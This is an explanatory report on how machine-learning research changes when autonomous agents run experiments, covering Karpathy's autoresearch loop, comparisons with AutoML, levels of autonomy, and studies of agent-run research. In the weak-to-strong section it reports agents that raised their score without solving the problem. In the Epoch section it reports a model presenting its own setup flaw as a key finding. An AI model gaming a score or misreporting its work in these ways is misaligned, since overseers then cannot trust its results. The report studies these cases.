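# How the work of machine-learning researchers changes when autonomous agents run experiments

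## What an experiment-running agent does and what the researcher supplies

In machine learning, a research agent is a language model with tools that proposes experiments, writes the code for them, runs them, reads the results and repeats the process. Since early 2026, anyone with one graphics processor (GPU) and access to a coding agent has been able to leave one running overnight. A researcher who used to type in each change and wait for each run now writes a goal, some rules and a way to score results, and comes back later to a list of results that may or may not be real. Researchers have always had to specify and check experiments, but they used to do it a little at a time between runs, and now they do much of it before the first run and after the last.

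### An experiment by hand

A machine-learning model is a program with adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. Training adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Before training, someone has to choose the settings that training does not change, called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers in the model, the size of the correction made at each training step (the learning rate), and the number of examples used for each correction (the batch size). An experiment consists of changing a hyperparameter or the code, training a model, measuring how good it is, and comparing the result with the measurement from before the change.

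Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who also led AI work at Tesla, describes his own version of this routine in the notes to *nanochat*, his open-source code for training small chat models. He changes something in the code and retrains a twelve-layer model, which takes about five minutes. To see whether the change helped, he looks at plots of the model's error on text outside its training data, a composite test score, memory use and training speed.

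A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers measure it on separate data. They train models on a training set, compare candidates on a validation set during the search, and hold back a test set until the end. They don't use the test set to choose between models, because choosing is itself a way of fitting the data. If someone tries five hundred variants and keeps the one with the best validation score, part of its lead is probably luck with those particular examples, and it takes fresh data to find out how much.

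### One cycle of autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy gave this routine to an agent. *Autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a small working setup for training a language model on one GPU, and only three of its files matter.

The agent may not change `prepare.py`. This file downloads the text, builds the tokenizer (which cuts text into the tokens that a model reads), feeds data to the model, and contains the evaluator, the code that computes the score. With the evaluator off limits, the agent has to improve the score by improving the model, not by changing how the score is computed. In Karpathy's setup, the ban is only a written instruction. Users start an ordinary coding agent such as Claude or Codex in the folder and switch off its permission checks, so the agent could in principle edit the file anyway. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*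 (2026) describes three stricter test environments, in which the evaluator lies outside the code that the agents edit. In one of them, a protected program reads the score from the training log.

The agent edits only `train.py`, but it can change anything in that file. The file contains the whole model, the training loop and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into corrections). Karpathy confines the agent to one file so that a person can still read through its changes.

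The researcher writes `program.md`, which holds the agent's instructions in ordinary prose. Karpathy deliberately kept his own version bare and expects users to improve it, much as they would once have improved the training code. He has also said that AI wrote 90 per cent of it. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a paper on coding agents that build medical models for clinicians, has a fuller example. Under its program file, the agent must commit each edit to git, a tool that stores successive versions of code, before it runs anything. It must send the training output to a file, so that the log does not fill the model's context, and then search that file for the score. If there is no score, the run has crashed, and the agent reads the last fifty lines and tries to fix the problem. It kills any run that goes more than ten minutes over its time budget. It keeps a change that simplifies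 the code and leaves performance equal. It must not pause to ask a human whether to continue. A separate file covers the steps after the loop ends, including the final choice of model and the use of the test set.

In each cycle of Karpathy's version, the agent reads the program file and the current training code and picks a change, such as halving the batch size. It edits `train.py`, commits the edit and starts training. Training stops after five minutes, however far the model has got, and the evaluator computes the score on the validation set. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit as the new starting point. If not, it restores the previous version. Either way, it records the outcome and picks the next change.

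The score is validation bits per byte, or `val_bpb`, and lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score it, the evaluator goes through the validation text and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually comes next. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a token with probability 1/8 costs three. The score is the total cost divided by the length of the text in bytes:

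val_bpb = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / B

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, n is the number of tokens and B is the number of bytes. You can read the result as a compression rate. Ordinary text on a disk takes up eight bits per byte, so a model that scores 1 could in principle compress it to an eighth of its size. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens matters when models split text differently. A vocabulary of longer tokens splits the same text into fewer pieces that are each harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse, while the number of bytes stays the same.

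The five minutes are wall-clock time, excluding start-up and compilation. Giving every run the same time limit makes runs comparable even when the agent changes the model's size or design. But a faster GPU gets through more training in five minutes, so users with different hardware cannot compare their scores, a limitation Karpathy accepts. The time limit also affects which changes count as improvements. One of the first changes his agent kept was to halve the batch size, because smaller batches allow more correction steps before time runs out. When Karpathy himself tuned a much larger nanochat model over a longer run, it did better with the batch size doubled.

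The figure of "about 100 experiments a night" assumes five-minute runs, which come to twelve an hour, or 96 in eight hours of sleep. Real sessions vary around that rate. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) relays one user's account of an agent that ran 118 experiments in a little over twelve hours, just under ten an hour. In the same account, a different model failed to follow the instruction to loop forever, which may explain why program files contain such emphatic instructions not to stop.

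The harness is the code around the language model that gives it context, runs its experiments, scores them and keeps the records. Autoresearch's harness is little more than the fixed file, git and the tools that come with the coding agent. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) lists larger harnesses with tree search, a persistent store of findings, or separate agents in specialised roles, and notes that the more a harness does, the harder it is to tell how much the agent itself contributed to a result.

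### The first long runs

Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces the chart that Karpathy published at the launch, which shows 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. Besides the smaller batches, the kept changes include a longer period of declining learning rate at the end of training, a ninth layer, new learning rates for particular parts of the model, and shorter attention windows, which limit more of the layers to a short stretch of preceding text. A larger version on eight GPUs had by then run 276 experiments and kept 29. VentureBeat reported another overnight session in which the agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, or just under 3 per cent.

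All of these scores come from the validation set that the agent used to choose its changes, and Karpathy's description of autoresearch mentions no held-out test set. The most quoted result had a further check. Karpathy left a private version of autoresearch to work on a 12-layer nanochat model for two days. By his count, which Fortune (2026) also reported, it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. He then applied the helpful changes to a 24-layer model and entered it on nanochat's *Leaderboard*, where he keeps the records himself. The leaderboard measures "time to GPT-2", the hours that a machine with eight GPUs needs to train a model that outscores OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) on CORE, a composite of 22 tests. On 9 March 2026 the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11 per cent.

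Karpathy's notes on that entry show that he still had much to decide. He trained the model five times with identical code and got an average CORE score of 0.2690, comfortably above GPT-2's 0.2565. He could have used that margin to cut the training time further, but he chose not to because the validation loss was only slightly better than the previous record's (0.71808 against 0.71854) and he wanted to keep it lower. The leaderboard's rules also require judgements that no score captures. A change may be rejected if it bloats the code or seems too esoteric, and it must be principled enough to work for models of other depths.

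The entry is good evidence that changes found on a small model carried over to one twice as deep. But Karpathy did not give the same two days of computing to a person or to an older search method, so the 11 per cent cut does not show whether an agent was the best way to find those changes. In the entry just before it, the time fell 27 per cent, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, because Karpathy switched to a different training dataset after a tip from another contributor. An agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have tried that, because the dataset is set in the file it may not edit.

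The pattern spread quickly. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) applies it to aligning text with recordings of Quran recitation. The paper reduces the pattern to a frozen dataset, a frozen metric and one editable file, and argues that it suits any task with a metric that a script can compute quickly. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has published about 10,000 run logs from agents that worked on the nanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible.

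### How this differs from automated machine learning

Computers were choosing hyperparameters long before language models could write code. Automated machine learning (AutoML) algorithms search a space of models or settings that a person has fixed in advance. The person might specify a learning rate between two given values, four to twelve layers and a choice of three optimisers. The algorithm picks a combination, trains a model, records the score and picks another.

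The methods differ mainly in how they choose which combination of settings to try. Random search draws combinations at random from the permitted ranges, which works better than stepping through a regular grid when only a few of the settings matter much. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next combination, favouring those that look promising or whose scores are still very uncertain. Neural architecture search extends the approach to the layout of the network. A person defines the building blocks and the allowed ways of joining them, and an algorithm searches for a good arrangement.

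Most of the changes on Karpathy's launch chart were to quantities such as learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of layers, so a researcher could have listed them beforehand with a range for each. Autoresearch didn't require those ranges, and its agent could also change things that have no range of values.

A log in *Athanor* (2026) shows a clear case of this. An agent was training a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Twelve hours in, the agent compared the model's validation answers from before training with those after 25 steps. Most of the validation tasks used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, and on these tasks its answers tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. Training had not corrected this fault because the model had picked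 its tokens partly at random during training. The agent read the training software's source code and wrote a new routine that, by default, generates a quarter of the training answers with greedy decoding. An AutoML algorithm could have tried this only if a person had foreseen the fault and put the remedy on its list of options.

When a search picks from a list of options, the researcher knows in advance everything it could return. That isn't true of an agent that rewrites code, so the researcher also has to design what the agent is allowed to change. The table compares Karpathy's manual routine with the autoresearch loop.

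| Task | By hand | With a research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The researcher thinks of each change | The researcher writes goals and leads in the program file; the agent proposes each change |
| Code | The researcher edits the training code | The agent edits it, within the files that the researcher has opened |
| Launch | The researcher starts every run | The researcher starts the loop once; the agent starts every run |
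| Reading results | The researcher studies several plots after each run | The agent reads one score and keeps or reverts the change; the researcher reads the record afterwards |
| Objective | The researcher weighs several measures and can shift the emphasis between runs | The researcher picks one number and fixes the evaluator before the first run |
| Final judgement | The researcher decides whether to adopt a change of their own | The researcher decides whether to adopt a stack of changes that the agent wrote |

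## Which parts of a project to hand to the agent

In Karpathy's loop the agent does everything between the program file and the final list of results, but researchers can hand over less. A project includes jobs such as reading earlier work, writing data-processing code, tuning settings and deciding what a result means, and an agent may do some well and others badly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has split the research workflow of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anyone planning a campaign has to make a similar assessment on a smaller scale before anything else, because the program file, the search space and the evaluator all depend on which jobs the agent will do.

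### Five levels of autonomy

Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, sort the uses of AI in mathematics and machine-learning research into five levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, classical | Nothing | Does all the work with ordinary software |
| 1, consultant | Answers questions in a chat window: explains a concept, finds literature, looks for the hole in an argument | Asks the questions and judges the answers |
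| 2, typist | Writes code or text but does not run it | Makes the design decisions; accepts, edits or rejects each piece |
| 3, collaborator | Carries out a task from a description, runs the code and fixes what fails | Reviews each finished task and assigns the next |
| 4, research associate | Runs one experiment after another under a research plan, for hours or days | Sets the plan, reads the report at intervals, changes priorities and checks the results |

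The biggest step is from level 3 to level 4. A level-3 agent stops after each task, so the researcher sees every result before anything else depends on it. A level-4 agent chooses the next experiment itself, and if it misreads one result, the next ten experiments may build on the mistake. Autoresearch is an extreme case of level 4 because its agent loops until someone stops it.

Zimmer and colleagues expect the researcher to check on the agent more often than that. The researcher starts by supplying a question, criteria for judging answers, the software and data, and any earlier work, including failed approaches. The agent asks about anything unclear, drafts a plan, and begins once the researcher approves it. While the experiments continue, the researcher reads the agent's running report from time to time and adjusts the plan. The longest session ran for more than 20 hours. Zimmer and colleagues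 warn that even with these reviews, an agent can follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the plan lacks detail. It also can't guarantee that its ideas are new, so the researcher still has to know the literature.

One project can use several levels at once. A researcher might ask a chatbot about a loss function, have a coding agent build the data pipeline and check it line by line, and then leave a tuning run going overnight.

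### Conditions for handing work over

Zimmer and colleagues recommend level 4 where the search space is large, which is sensible because an agent will try far more variants than a person has patience for. Many tasks with a large search space are still bad ones to delegate, though. The task also needs a score that comes back quickly and rises only when what the researcher cares about improves. At five minutes a run, the agent can be wrong most of the time, as Karpathy's was, and still be useful. If each run took two days, the same agent would produce three or four results a week, and a person could easily read each one and choose the next experiment.

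Failures also have to do little harm. A crash on a private GPU wastes a few minutes, while a badly chosen run on a large cluster can waste thousands of dollars. Zimmer and colleagues run their agents inside a container, an isolated environment that keeps an unattended session from damaging the host machine. The researcher must also be able to undo what the agent does. Git can restore an earlier version of the code in a second, but it can't recover money already spent or, in most cases, an overwritten dataset. Finally, someone must already have defined the question clearly enough for a measurement to answer it.

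Tuning a training recipe usually meets all of these conditions. There is already a score, a short run takes little compute, and the agent can revert any edit. The main risk is that settings that work in a five-minute run won't work in a full-size one, as happened with Karpathy's batch size. A few full-size runs at the end will show whether they do.

Choosing a new architecture only partly meets these conditions. The agent can write the code, and the evaluator can rank two designs on a small model. But the ranking may change as the models grow, and a new design needs its own tuned learning rate, so each fair comparison takes many runs. A single score also doesn't show whether the design runs efficiently on the available hardware or fits the team's existing software. It makes sense to let an agent screen variants at level 4 and to drop back to level 3 for comparisons that need a lot of compute,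 with a person deciding which design to adopt.

Deciding whether a research question is worth asking meets none of the conditions. It has no evaluator. Feedback comes from other researchers and takes months to arrive, and by then the team has spent time it can't recover. An agent can still help at level 1, by finding earlier work or listing objections.

### A well-prepared problem with a fixed score

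The strongest result for agents comes from a problem that people had prepared with great care. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. It is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The objective was the "performance gap recovered":

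PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak teacher's score, "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and "student" is the strong model's score after training with only the weak teacher's help. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on a dataset of chat answers, where the model predicts which of two answers people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

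Before the agents started, the researchers chose the problem and the metric. They picked two models small enough that each fine-tuning run took less than two hours, with a wide enough gap between them to leave room for improvement. They removed obvious shortcuts from the data, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect code solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't guess the label from the difficulty alone. They kept the correct labels out of the agents' reach and put the evaluator on a separate server. They also supplied working code for the older methods and a forum where the agents could share findings.

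Assigning each agent a broad research direction also helped. Wen and colleagues compared agents that had their own directions with nine agents that had none. The agents without directions soon crowded into a few approaches, such as training the model on its own predictions, and they improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. But tighter guidance hurt performance. In development runs, agents did worse under a fixed sequence of steps than with no prescribed workflow, because the steps pushed them into full training runs when a quick, small test would have shown that an idea rested on a false assumption. Giving agents a long list of specific ideas that Claude had generated beforehand also made results worse. These trials were informal, but they suggest a workable split in which people set the objective and the broad directions, and the agent chooses the specific ideas and the order of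 work.

The agents' lead over people, 0.97 to 0.23, is less impressive than it looks. The two researchers spent a week tuning known methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. So the agents beat well-tuned published methods, not researchers who had put equal effort into new ideas. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server without limit, which, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

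Some of the agents' discoveries transferred better than others. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on chat data and applied them to checking mathematics and code, changing only the hyperparameters. The best-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before any training, which were much poorer for code. The team also tried one of the agents' top ideas, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues tried only one way of drawing out the larger model's preferences, and they suspect it worked badly.

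In a follow-up in August 2026, agents found methods that transferred better. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had them look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, such as deception. For each kind, the agents found a method that improved the score on the target benchmark without making the model less capable. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Anthropic had withheld from the search, and on models more than four times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, against 20 per cent for human researchers. The 28 people in the comparison had at most eight hours, so nobody yet knows how they would have done on a normal research schedule.

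### A fixed score in a wide search space

Giving an agent a good score to optimize doesn't make it search widely. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a trial at Nokia Bell Labs. When something goes wrong in a telephone network, an engineer files a ticket, and the company wants software that searches hundreds of thousands of documents for the one that deals with the same fault. The agents' objective was Recall@1, the share of queries for which the first document returned is correct. They could change the text-matching model, how the software prepares the documents, and the choice of training examples.

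Min and colleagues ran eight campaigns, varying the language model behind the agent, whether one agent or a team did the work, and how much the documentation revealed about the company's best existing system. The best campaign reached a Recall@1 of 0.343 in 17 experiments. An ordinary fine-tuned model built by people had scored 0.200, and a published combination of several such models had scored 0.251. The company's best system, also built by people, scores 0.380.

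On that measure the agent got 90 per cent of the way. It did less well on Recall@10, which covers only the first ten documents, scoring 0.630 against the company system's 0.783. The company's system combines several models, adds training data written by a language model, and re-sorts the first results in a second pass, which plausibly explains the gap. No agent tried any of these techniques, even in the three campaigns whose documentation described them. The agents kept adjusting one model, often without looking at the data. For example, they raised the maximum document length from 256 tokens to 384 without checking how long the documents were.

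When Min and colleagues left the search space undefined, the agents mostly adjusted learning rates and training length. The team then added switches to the code for preparing documents and choosing training data. The agents mainly used them to flip between the listed options and wrote little new code. By then the campaign was much like AutoML with a language model choosing the settings. Researchers who want a particular technique tried should probably make it an explicit task, because mentioning one in the background notes had no effect in this campaign.

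The campaign took ten weeks, against about ten months for the human-built system, and a single campaign cost roughly $150 to $200 with the cheaper of the two commercial models. But this wasn't a controlled comparison with people, because the agents began with a dataset, a codebase, an evaluation pipeline and baselines that people had built, and people monitored the campaigns and stopped them. Some of the ten months of human work therefore went into the agents' starting point, and Min and colleagues say the two efforts weren't independent.

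They also conclude that using several agents made no real difference, which is hard to reconcile with their own results. The five single-agent campaigns scored between 0.27 and 0.34, and the three team campaigns scored between 0.20 and 0.27. But the teams started from a different, smaller text model, which may explain the gap just as well as teamwork does.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, set a harder test with a fixed score. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The paper's technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 per cent of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The two tests set very different bars, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Wen and colleagues. Wen's agents had to beat older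 methods after a week of tuning, while Owen and Bye's had to match a new idea that had already proved successful. Owen and Bye's test covered only one technique, but for now it would be unwise to count on an agent for a project's central new idea.

### Questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when nobody supplies a score. The researchers gave an agent the central questions of two papers that their teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. They then asked those teams to review what the agent wrote. One question was about the "personas" that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data going into a model for tables has changed in character. The answers weren't online, and the reviewers had spent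 months on these problems.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and access to rented GPUs, the open web and several AI reviewing tools. The authors gave one of the resulting papers 2 out of 6, a reject, and the other 1, a strong reject.

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures. The agents misjudged the standard for publishable research. They tested reasonable hypotheses on small datasets, often synthetic or picked by hand, and presented the negative results as substantial findings. They also responded to criticism without creativity. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts, often for the reasons human reviewers gave later, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They backtracked badly. The agent working on tables dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days documenting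 that nothing had worked. They managed their resources poorly, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Finally, they drifted from their instructions, and breaking the page limit would alone have disqualified both papers.

In other respects the agents did well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones that the authors themselves had started with. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no serious attempt to misrepresent results. The damage came when the agents decided that an idea had failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on one approach after five. A researcher who had looked in on the first day and asked whether the test was big enough to reject anything might have changed the rest of the week. For open-ended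 work, then, the first review should come early, before the agent has discarded its best ideas. (Agents can also get stuck late in long campaigns with a fixed score, which is a separate problem.)

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The study's design also made weak papers more likely, since the agent had to submit something and couldn't report that it had no answer. But the AI reviewers, which had no such stake, also mostly rejected the drafts.

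### Checking results and having ideas

A much larger experiment suggests that agents are better at checking research than at choosing it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and many co-authors. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies, shared them on a server and reviewed one another's work. People provided hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments used language models small enough for other agents to rerun the work.

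Agents checked results well when they could run code. They recomputed headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. When one agent turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion. Agents that only read the text did far worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Agents were also poor at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 per cent presented this as proof that there was no effect, although an experiment may have been too small to find one.

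The preprint compares 125 agent studies with 166 human papers on continual learning (teaching a model new things without its forgetting old ones). It found that 90 per cent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or problem, compared with 20 per cent of the agent studies. In most of the agent studies, the agents diagnosed a fault in a test setup they had built themselves. Only 11 per cent of the agent studies offered a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76 per cent of the human papers.

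That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which select for novelty, and the agent studies had not been selected that way. In a blinded comparison with 202 ordinary human preprints, the agent papers scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale and about two points higher for rigour. But the judges in that comparison were language models reading text, and the same preprint reports that all 21 text-only judging setups in another test failed a simple check with scrambled words. The evidence that agents produced fewer new ideas is therefore decent, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

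An agent with access to the code and outputs is good at auditing experiments run by other people or agents. It should rerun the analysis, because an agent that only reads the report can't reliably tell a flaw from an honest statement of a limitation.

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, which includes planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. This work calls for the same kind of judgement as machine-learning experiments, though most of it doesn't involve running them. Staff grade each output by hand against the standard they expect of a human colleague, and a score of 100 per cent means that Epoch could safely automate the task. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

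*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. The models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A score of 65 per cent can hide a mistake like that, and a researcher would have to throw out the conclusion however good the rest of the work was.

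The November round tested newer models, with the same result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

### Limits of the harness and of the model

Some of these failures probably come from the harness. Kirgis and colleagues used OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and a bug in it forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other. The agent lost some of its accumulated context at each restart. The agents also lost track of instructions as the harness compressed their long histories. A harness that repeats the rules at every step might prevent this. At Nokia Bell Labs, agents went idle despite instructions never to stop, until Min and colleagues wrote a short script that restarted the session whenever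 it ended.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the harness explanation by rerunning the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It also found a real dataset whose character had changed, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on synthetic changes. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new. How an agent spends its budget therefore seems to depend heavily on the setup, but both agents showed weak experimental judgement.

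It is harder to say how long that weakness will last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from tests of public models that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Wen's agents ran on Opus 4.6 and Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran on Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The best sign that the weakness persists in newer models is Epoch's October test, in which GPT-6 Astra mistook a flaw in its own set-up for a finding.

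Epoch's staff now partly automate simple chart-making. Epoch dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Other research groups could work out which tasks to hand over in the same way, by keeping a few finished, unpublished tasks, giving them to each new model, and having the people who did the original work grade the output.

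## Setting what the agent may change and the limits it must keep

After choosing a job for the agent, the researcher has to decide what the agent may change and which limits every candidate must stay within. Most of what AutoML researchers learned about defining search spaces still applies.

### How AutoML specifies a search space

In AutoML, the search space is a list of settings with a permitted range for each. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, write it as a product of sets:

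Λ = Λ₁ × Λ₂ × … × Λₗ

Each Λᵢ is the set of values the search may try for one setting. These can be numbers between two bounds, whole numbers or named options. A candidate takes one value from each set.

A range needs a scale as well as a minimum and a maximum. Suppose the learning rate may lie between 0.00001 and 0.1. *PyHopper* (2022), a paper on a tuning library, points out that if an algorithm draws values evenly from that interval, half of them will be above 0.05. Only one in a hundred will be below 0.001, although the best value could easily be 0.0003. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold step (0.00001 to 0.0001, 0.0001 to 0.001 and so on) gets a quarter of the draws.

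Some settings apply only when another setting has a particular value. *Open Source Vizier* (2022), which describes Google's tuning software, gives the example of a search over linear models, neural networks and random forests, each with its own settings. Vizier lets the user attach each of these settings to its model type, so the algorithm doesn't waste runs changing settings that have no effect.

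Here is a small search space for tuning an image classifier. It includes two common optimisers, SGD and Adam. In this space, only SGD uses the momentum setting, which controls how much of each correction carries over into the next.

| Setting | Values to try | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD, Adam | 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 5 |
| Momentum (SGD only) | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | 3 |
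| Layers | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 5 |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 | 4 |

With SGD there are 5 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 300 combinations, and with Adam there are 5 × 5 × 4 = 100, for a total of 400. If the researcher forgot to tie momentum to SGD, the list would grow to 600, including 200 repeats. At five minutes a run, 400 combinations take 33 hours. Adding one more setting with five values would make 2,000 combinations, which would take almost a week.

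If the best model uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, but the researcher has copied a range of 0.001 to 0.1 from an older project, no search algorithm can find that model. The search still reports a winner, and it finishes sooner because only 240 combinations remain. The only visible sign is that the best candidates all have a learning rate of 0.001, the edge of the range, so it is worth checking for this and widening the range if it happens. But if every range is enormous from the start, the search may need too much computing to be practical, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns.

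*Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) reports a case in which a restriction prevented a search from finding the best change. The system worked on Karpathy's training task with a less powerful GPU than his, and the most valuable change was to cut the batch size from 524,288 tokens to between 131,072 and 262,144. The language model running the search tried a larger batch first, which made the score worse. In one version of the system, a supervising loop responded by freezing the batch size, so the search couldn't try a smaller one.

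### Lessons from architecture search

Around 2017, neural architecture search was one of the most compute-intensive kinds of machine-learning research. Early methods took thousands of GPU-days to find one good network, and later ones used increasingly elaborate algorithms to reduce the compute needed. Several groups then compared those algorithms with random choice.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, used random search but stopped unpromising runs early. Their method reached a test error of 2.85 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, compared with a published 2.89 per cent for ENAS, a leading search method. The two also performed almost equally on a standard language task. Another method, DARTS, still beat random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

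In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with no search. For each method, they drew eight architectures at random from its own search space, trained them in the same way and averaged their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best method beat that average by less than 1 per cent, and several methods fell below the average on other datasets. They also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space, and accuracy ranged only from 96.18 to 97.56 per cent. The designers of that space had left very few bad networks in it. Changing the training recipe, which people had also designed, moved accuracy by more than three percentage points.

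*On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019) kept random search as the method, changed only the search space, and got clearly different results. Some newer spaces also had an advantage because their designers had removed operations that earlier searches never picked.

Despite these results, random search is not always good enough. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) explains that, in expectation, *k* random draws will include a candidate from the top 100/*k* per cent of the space, so a hundred draws should reach about the top 1 per cent. That is plenty if most candidates are good, but useless if only one in a million is. The survey also cites work in which random search did badly in large spaces.

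The search space determines how good the best candidate can be, and the search method affects only how quickly and how closely a campaign approaches it. People put most of their knowledge into the space, by choosing the building blocks and leaving out what they know will fail, which is why the space, more than the algorithm, was the main human contribution to architecture search.

The same seems to hold when a language model writes the candidates. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave several methods $20 each to improve bounds on nine mathematical problems. A simple method showed the model a random selection of earlier programs and asked for new ones. It matched or beat the much more complicated ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, though the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. On one problem, every method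 lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated that problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as the first.

### Settings, one file or the whole repository

An agent's search space depends mainly on how much of the code the researcher opens to it. There are three common choices.

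| Scope | What the agent can reach | Work for the reviewer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings only | Any combination of listed values | Compare two short lists of numbers | The best answer lies outside the list |
| One training file | New architectures, optimisers, losses and schedules | Read the changes in one file | Bugs, and code that grows harder to follow |
| Whole repository | Also data processing, shared libraries and any evaluation code left open | Trace effects across many files | The agent changes the data or the scoring, and old scores no longer compare with new ones |

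*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which covers spacecraft control problems, gives its agent the narrowest scope. The agent gets a table of settings and the range the software accepts for each, such as a learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.01, but no hint of which values are good. It must also label each proposal by type (data, optimiser, architecture and so on), so a reviewer can quickly see which types it never tried.

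A short list of settings also suits classical methods. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) pairs an agent with a statistical model that predicts scores. That model needs a defined set of settings. Extending it to code edits is hard because treating each edit as a separate option ignores the similarities between them.

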